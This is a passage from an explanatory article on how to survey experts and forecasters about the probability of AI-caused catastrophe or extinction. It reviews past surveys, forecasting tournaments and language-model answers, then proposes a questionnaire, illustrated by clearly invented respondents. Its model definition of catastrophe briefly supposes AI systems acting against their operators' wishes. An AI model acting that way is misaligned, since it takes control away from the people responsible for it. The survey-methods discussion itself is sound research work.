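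Rounding to 5% or 10% is less serious. A researcher whose credence is 7% will probably write one or the other, so an answer of 5% might mean anything from about 3% to 7%. Grace acknowledges that many of the people who wrote 0% or 1% may have meant a small fraction of a percent, but that has almost no effect on the mean and none on the median. Rounding matters most when comparing two medians, such as the 5% median and the 10% median when the question mentioned control.

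Grace and colleagues also found some numbers that probably reflect confusion. When they asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding, researchers or data, far more people than they expected answered exactly 0% or 100%.

### Forecasters with a track record

To get more considered numbers, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people months to think and rewarded accuracy in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on various risks and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. They debated in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organizers gave them background material that included any earlier estimates, which may have influenced their numbers.

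The table shows the median forecasts for 2100, as reported in a post by the institute and Rose Hadshar.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Their median for extinction was 6% when they first answered in private, compared with 0.5% for the superforecasters. The gap later narrowed in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views. Both groups seem to have had firmer opinions than the college graduates, whose answers fell so far when the form changed. Individual estimates still varied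 enormously around the medians. Even excluding answers of exactly zero, the superforecasters' highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest.

The organizers could not reward anyone for being right about 2100, so for distant dates they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters did well mainly at predicting each other, and that they are a small community that has discussed forecasts a great deal.

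By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* identifies how fast AI had improved as the biggest surprise. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
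| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a weak reason to believe the experts about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate a person had been and how probable they considered any of the long-term risks.

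Exam scores also measure only how capable AI becomes. To estimate the chance of extinction, a forecaster must also judge whether people will keep control of AI, whether it would have any reason to harm them, and how they would defend themselves. Nobody has scored those judgments, and four results about AI's abilities don't show how accurate they are.

The results do give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates, and a follow-up survey from the tournament suggests how much. In it, 78 of them estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Their median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. Even if they had been certain of that timeline, their typical estimate would have stayed well below the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement must have been about what happens after AI becomes powerful,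 which test scores don't measure.

### 241 models with one answer

Researchers' answers to the Expert Survey's general question about extinction varied five times as much as language models' answers. On November 6, 2026, Kauk put the question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from models released since March 2026 varied even less than those from older models.

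The language models' agreement on 10% is less impressive than the same answer from 241 people who had each studied the evidence separately, because the models learn from much of the same text, which probably includes news reports and papers about this survey. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar, and others may have relied on them without saying so. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably resemble an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training that shapes how models respond. Counting the models as further support for the experts' figures may therefore mean counting the same experts twice.

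Simple averaging does not explain why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of the technology, or only more exposure to what worried people write. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate. Kauk used a single prompt, asking for a probability between 0 and 1, so we don't know whether a "1 in X" question would have changed the models' estimates as it changed the college graduates'.

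### False precision

All this may seem to support people who would rather not use numbers at all. Barack Obama complained that probabilities can disguise uncertainty, after his advisers gave very different figures for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Pakistan. Lohn objects similarly to single probabilities for AI risk. A figure of 5% looks calculated even when someone chose it in a few seconds.

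*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, found that numerical forecasts became less accurate when rounded to wider bands, like those that probability words imply. The study used 764,448 forecasts about world events whose outcomes were known, from a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. A later version is titled *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017).

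Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to forecast mass killings, that "false precision" can be a real concern. But she said that using words or coarse scales instead of precise numbers loses information, and that the loss is greatest for the best forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events.

On some of its other questions, the Expert Survey offered verbal options in which "unlikely" meant 10% to 40%, with only one option below that. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the experts' 3% and the graduates' 1 in 30 million for AI risk would all fall under that lowest option.

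Friedman's results don't show that experts have equally useful knowledge about extinction, because his forecasters answered questions that events soon settled and so could learn from their mistakes. Forecasters of advanced AI lack such a record, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under the researchers' direction. They advise governments to use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, without relying on exact probabilities. This advice is sensible, but governments can't prepare for everything, so they still need some idea of which dangers are more likely.

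How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. The $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. The government should buy it if it believes the superforecasters' 0.38%, the experts' 3% or the 19.4% mean from the Expert Survey's highest-scoring question, but not if it believes the chance is 1 in 30 million. The differences between the Expert Survey's wordings would not change this decision, but a format effect as large as the one in the public experiment would.

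Experts' opinions would be no more settled if surveys asked for words instead of numbers. An expert who would write 5% on one form and 1 in a million on another is just as unsure when she agrees that a catastrophe is plausible. Asking for numbers at least lets researchers detect her uncertainty by asking twice.

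## How to design a survey that measures experts' probabilities

A better survey would define one catastrophe, ask experts how probable it is, and ask for the lowest probability they would call "plausible". If 36% of experts, for example, agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, the two answers would show how much of that agreement comes from worry and how much comes from the way they use the word. The questions would fit on one page, but most of the work is in choosing the event, checking that respondents understand it the same way, and finding out who didn't answer.

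### Decide what the result is for

The government considering the $1 billion safeguard needs to know whether the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A survey whose lowest answer is "under 5%" would be useless to it, however many experts took part. Someone who wants to know whether a field is growing more worried needs to ask the same people the same question again later. A professional society deciding whether to fund more safety research may only need to know what its members want, rather than what probabilities they would give.

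One way to check a survey's purpose is to write down, before it starts, two possible results and what each would change. If a median of 2% and a median of 20% would lead to the same decision, the survey needs a different question. Without this check, people may use the result to answer a question the survey wasn't designed for, as journalists did when they treated a survey about controversies in NLP as a forecast.

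### Fix the event

The definition has to specify the catastrophe's size, cause and deadline, and anything respondents should assume. Size is harder to specify than it looks. Saeri and colleagues gave their panel a scale with five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm, including deaths and damage to democracy. At first they counted a financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic, but pilot testing showed that some AI risks might already cost more than that each year, so they raised the threshold to $100 billion. The next level down still ended at $10 billion, which left no place for a loss of $50 billion. They also acknowledge that the harms within a level may not be equally bad. For example, permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths instead of one million.

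The simplest solution is to use one measure of severity, such as the number of deaths, and to ask separately about any other harm that matters. The threshold makes a large difference. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030, far below those of their own panel, for which one million deaths was enough.

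Conditional questions are also hard to word. The Delphi panel's estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of those efforts short because they feared that a detail such as a share of national income would influence the answers, but this means that each expert may have imagined different policies.

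Conditional estimates, such as LEAP's separate estimates for slow and rapid progress, are also not overall probabilities. It is better to ask for the overall probability unless the survey is specifically about the condition.

A definition has failed if respondents' comments describe different events. It may also have failed if the average probability is higher for a narrow event than for a broader one that includes it, as in the Expert Survey's questions about extinction.

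### Ask for a number and leave room for small ones

Respondents should write their own percentage, with decimals if they like. The main difficulty is at the bottom of the scale, where 1% and 0.01% look almost the same but differ by a factor of 100. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer tested a remedy in research on swine flu (*Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, 2011). People marked their chances of catching the disease, and of dying if they caught it, on a line from 0% to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% then got a second question with more options in that range. Fewer people gave a final answer of zero, and the revised answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behavior toward the disease.

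A survey on AI could use the same two steps, with options at 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and below. It should show each option both as a percentage and as "1 in X", since people react differently to the two. It should not list lightning strikes or other rare events, because they may influence the answers. Some people who wrote 1% might choose a smaller number just because the form offers one, so it would be wise to give the second question to a random half of respondents at first and compare the two groups.

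An answer of exactly 50% also needs a follow-up question, to separate people who think the event is as likely as not from people who have no idea.

### What wide answer bins conceal

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the talk, he and the moderator, the physicist Greg Kestin, asked the audience a question about extinction, which people answered by choosing from seven probability ranges. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports that the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

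Kestin and Soares counted the poll's lowest range, "Under 5%", as 2.5% and the next range, 5% to 20%, as 12.5%. The poll would therefore have recorded no change for someone who arrived with a probability of 4% and left with 0.01%, but a rise of 10 percentage points for someone who moved from 4% to 6%.

Counting each answer at the midpoint of its range made little difference at Harvard, where the average answer was about 50%, but it would matter a great deal for AI researchers. Their median answer to the question that Kestin and Soares adapted was 5%, which falls in the 5–20% range. The midpoint of that range is 12.5%, two and a half times as high.

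The ranges also had labels. The label for "under 5%" was "very unlikely or impossible", so a person who took a 4% chance of extinction very seriously had to tick the same box as someone who thought it impossible. The label for 20–40% was "possible but unlikely", which might suggest to respondents that "possible" starts at 20%. Anyone whose answer was exactly 20% or 40% could choose between two ranges. If a survey has to use ranges, the boundaries should avoid round numbers, because so many people give round numbers as answers.

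People were also asked to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded by outside intervention. An attendee who expected governments to step in could have answered 60% under that assumption while putting the overall probability at 20%.

### Let people give a range or decline

Some experts have a definite number in mind, while others would accept anything between 1% and 30%. A survey can distinguish them by asking for the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable. But in Mandel and Irwin's experiment with verbal and numerical probabilities, about 19% of people gave a best estimate outside their own range. An online form can flag this mistake immediately so that the respondent can correct it.

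Respondents also need a way to say that they can't answer or that the question makes no sense. The NLP survey offered both options, but people seldom use the second. Many respondents commented that statements about whether language models "understand" language were harder to judge without a definition, yet Michael and colleagues found that only 3% to 5% marked any of those statements as ill-posed. A low rate of objections is therefore weak evidence that a question is clear, so a comment box is worth including.

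It is also worth asking respondents to explain their probabilities, if they have time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. Few people contacted by unsolicited email will do that much, but a survey can reasonably ask them for one sentence for and one against.

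### Interview a few people first

Holding six to ten interviews before the survey can reveal problems that no statistical analysis will fix later. The interviewer asks each respondent to think aloud while answering, and then to describe the catastrophe they had in mind. If two people both answer 5%, but one was thinking of a failed power grid and the other of human extinction, the survey's definition of catastrophe needs more work.

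Saeri and colleagues tested their severity scale in this way with six experts and changed some of the levels as a result. Grace and colleagues tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. Michael and colleagues ran six pilots with about 26 people and asked them in group video calls whether any questions seemed leading and why someone might refuse to answer or give up halfway. Their item on catastrophe still drew a lot of criticism in the real survey. Perhaps the pilot respondents had no objections to it, but people in a group call may also assume that everyone else read the sentence as they did. Asking each person separately to restate the item in their own words would be a better test.

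### Recruit people who don't already care

The invitation should go to a list drawn up in advance, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and say little about the topic. Grace and colleagues first tested whether payment raised the response rate by offering $50 to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a much higher rate, so the researchers offered the money to everyone and sent four reminders in just over a week.

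Saeri and colleagues needed specialists in 24 risks and recruited them partly through referrals and a public form on which experts could nominate themselves. They warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Their experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so some risks were rated by as few as 34 people. This may have raised the estimates further.

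To check whether worried experts were more likely to reply, the organizers can compare people who replied at once with those who needed three reminders. If the late group is much less worried, the people who never replied may be less worried still. A short follow-up survey of people who never replied gives better evidence. Suppose 15% of those invited reply, with a mean credence of 16%. The organizers then pick 100 of the others at random and ask them only the main question, and the 50 who answer have a mean of 8%. If those 50 are typical of everyone who ignored the original survey, the mean for the whole list is about 9%.

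### Test the wording on random halves

If the organizers randomly give each respondent one of two versions of a question, any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the wording. For AI experts, the most valuable comparison would be between asking for a percentage and asking for a "1 in X" chance.

Small surveys can detect only large effects. Individual answers to the Expert Survey's questions typically differed from the mean by 23 to 26 percentage points. If a survey the size of the NLP one were split in two, each half would have about 160 people, and chance alone could easily produce a 5-point gap between their means. Such a survey would probably have missed the 3-point gap that Grace and colleagues found between extinction from AI advances and extinction from loss of control. If the two halves differ, the organizers should publish both results.

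### A model questionnaire

The following draft turns the nuclear-war item into a question about probability. Respondents see the definition with every question except the first.

Respondents first read a definition of the event: before the end of 2100, more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, and AI systems are a main cause, meaning that the deaths would probably not have happened without something an AI system did or recommended. The definition includes accidents, bad advice that people followed, and systems acting against their operators' wishes, but excludes cases in which people deliberately used AI to kill. Respondents should take into account how they expect AI, companies and governments to change. A random half then answer the 2022 statement, word for word, with its original answer options. Next, all respondents give the probability of the event as a percentage, or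 tick "I can't give one number" or "The question doesn't make sense" and explain why. Those who answer 1% or less choose the closest option from 1% (1 in 100), 0.1% (1 in 1,000), 0.01% (1 in 10,000), 0.001% (1 in 100,000), smaller than that, or impossible. Those who answer exactly 50% say whether they mean that the event is as likely as not or that they have no idea. All respondents then give the lowest and highest probabilities they would consider reasonable, given what they know now. They also give the best reason to expect the event and the best reason to doubt it, and rate the evidence on each side as none, weak, moderate or strong. Finally, they give the lowest probability at which they would call an event this serious "plausible" or, if they don't use the word for a probability, explain what they mean by it.

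The death toll matches the one in LEAP's question, so researchers can compare the results. The definition avoids the word "decisions", which some NLP researchers objected to. It excludes deliberate killing because the original item seems to. A survey about all dangers from AI would need a second question about deliberate killing.

Half of the respondents see the old statement first, so that the new definition can't affect how they read it. The other half never see the old statement, so if the two halves give different probabilities, it has probably influenced the answers. The *threshold question* comes last because people who have just said that "plausible" starts at 5% might adjust their probabilities to fit. They may also choose a threshold that makes their earlier answers look consistent. Asking some of them about the threshold a week later would reduce that risk.

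### Five invented respondents

Suppose five researchers complete the questionnaire, all from the half that sees the 2022 statement.

| | 2022 statement | Credence | Range | Evidence for / against | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | 2% | 0.5–10% | weak / moderate | 1% |
| Ben | disagree | 20% | 10–40% | strong / moderate | 50% |
| Chloe | disagree | 0%, then 0.01% | 0.001–0.1% | weak / strong | 5% |
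| David | weakly agree | 50%, then "no idea" | 1–90% | weak / weak | none: "can't rule it out" |
| Elena | disagree | 10% | 5–20% | moderate / moderate | 5% |

The old survey would have found that 40% of experts consider a catastrophe plausible. The credences show that Ben, who disagreed, thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as Ana does, even though she agreed. He disagreed because he has a higher threshold for calling something plausible.

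Chloe's first answer was zero. Her second answer shows that she doesn't think the event is impossible, and a 0.01% chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people is still 80,000 expected deaths.

David's answer affects the average most. With his 50% included, the mean is 16.4% and the median is 10%. Without it, the mean is 8% and the median is 6%. Leaving him out assumes that he would think like the other four if he had a view, so it is better to use his range as well. The mean would be 6.6% if he answered 1% and 24.4% if he answered 90%.

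Elena disagreed with the statement even though her credence is above her threshold. Perhaps she doesn't think that AI systems make decisions, or perhaps the second hedge, "could", put her off. Her comments may show why she disagreed. If many people answered like Elena, thresholds would not explain agreement for a large part of the group, and researchers would know not to rely on that explanation when they interpret older surveys.

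The evidence ratings, a simple version of Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, help distinguish people who might give similar probabilities. If David had to give a number, he might choose Elena's 10%. But Elena sees moderate evidence on both sides, while David has seen little on either, so one good study would probably change his mind more than hers.

### For experts who won't give a number

Some experts will refuse to write down a percentage. One alternative is to ask them yes/no questions with the same thresholds for everyone, such as whether the chance is at least 10%. A few such questions considerably narrow the range of possible means. Suppose 36% of a group say that the chance is at least 10%. The group's mean could then be anything from 3.6% to 42%. If 10% of the group also say that the chance is at least 50%, and 60% say that it is at least 1%, the mean must be between about 8% and 26%.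 The first number people see may influence them, so the order of the questions should vary at random.

A survey can also ask for only a range instead of a single number. This suits experts who think that a point estimate would misrepresent what they know, but a range of 1% to 30% doesn't show whether the expert considers 2% or 25% more likely. Experts may also interpret the ends of the range differently. One may give the full span of figures she has heard from sensible colleagues, and another the span she would bet on.

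The third option is a scale of words with official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "likely" for anything above 66%. In US intelligence reports the word means 55% to 80%, and in NATO reports it means 60% to 90%. British intelligence has its own scale, which includes "realistic possibility". Neither the IPCC nor US intelligence includes "plausible" on its main scale.

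*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that people who write about AI safety adopt the IPCC's terms, which have survived 30 years of public controversy. It also identifies the main problem, that AI risk sometimes calls for more extreme probabilities than these scales can express, and recommends using numbers in those cases. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. The lowest US category covers everything below 5%, and NATO's everything below 10%. On the US scale, experts with credences of 4% and 0.0001% would give the same answer.

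### Printing the numbers beside the words

If a survey does use words for probabilities, their official meanings should appear next to them every time. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse, and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

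A random quarter of participants saw only the probability words. Others could click on a link to a table of official meanings, or hold the mouse over a word to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets after each word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by how much a person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1% to 15%, and the official range was 5% to 20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, for a score of 53%. The average score was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for those who saw the numbers in brackets. The table and the mouse-over text hardly helped, with averages of 39% and 40%. This was partly because fewer than half of the people who could use them did.

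This scoring method penalizes narrow ranges. Someone who thinks "even chance" means 45% to 55% scores only 50%, even though that range is entirely inside NATO's official range of 40% to 60%. In 2021 Mandel and Irwin rescored the data without that penalty. Agreement was higher in all the groups, but printing the numbers helped just as much as it had under the original scoring.

Their own experiment suggests that the words may be unnecessary. Participants studied NATO's scale and then read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, die. Some saw only a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), some saw only its numerical range, and some saw both. Among those who saw only a word, the median estimate was close to 50% for each word, although they had just seen the official meanings. Participants who saw only the range understood the forecast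 as well as those who saw both.

These participants were members of the public interpreting someone else's forecast. Experts choosing an answer for themselves may pay more attention to a definition, but there is little reason to rely on that. A survey could offer the ranges alone, and add words only if they make pilot respondents more willing to answer.

### When to ask whether people agree

An agree/disagree item works well for measuring an attitude, particularly if other surveys have used the same wording. The Harvard audience also judged the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 93% agreed before the talk. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who took a survey in 2024. These groups differ in many ways, but they all responded to the same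 wording, and the statement is about priorities, which respondents couldn't express as a probability.

Such items can also show which opinions go together. Field found that people who wanted to develop AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who wanted never to build it averaged 1.8. A question about the probability of extinction would not have revealed that disagreement. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, can distort patterns like this one, so it helps to reverse the wording of some items for a random half of respondents.

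Attitudes should not be treated as a rough measure of probability. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. They note that someone might be concerned about a development because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and that the answers don't show which. In the Delphi study, relying too much on AI ranked eighth when experts chose their top concerns, but 20th of the 24 risks when experts estimated severity.

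### How to report the results

A survey report should give the exact wording of the question, the number of people invited, the number who answered, the share who declined the question, the full distribution of answers, and the median and mean. If the organizers tried several wordings, the report should include all the results. The table applies this template to the NLP item and to the Expert Survey's general question on extinction.

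| | NLP survey, 2022 | Expert Survey, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is it "plausible" that AI decisions "could cause" a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war? | What is the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? |
| Who answered | 327 of 6,323 eligible researchers, all volunteers | 2,778 of about 18,500 people invited, of whom 1,321 answered this question |
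| Declined the question | under 20% | about 4% on an average question |
| Distribution | 36% agreed or weakly agreed; 64% disagreed or weakly disagreed | 47% gave 10% or more; the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% |
| Median probability | not asked | 5% |
| Mean probability | not asked | 16.2% |
| Other wordings | none | means from 9.0% to 19.4% |

For the Expert Survey, the distribution should ideally be a chart of every answer in the published data, with the part below 1% enlarged.

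Fortune's headline on the NLP survey began "A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’". An editor using the template could have written "A third of language-AI researchers in 2022 survey call AI catastrophe ‘plausible’; they weren't asked how likely". An accurate headline for the Expert Survey would be "Typical AI researcher puts risk of human extinction or loss of control at 5%, but many say 10% or more".
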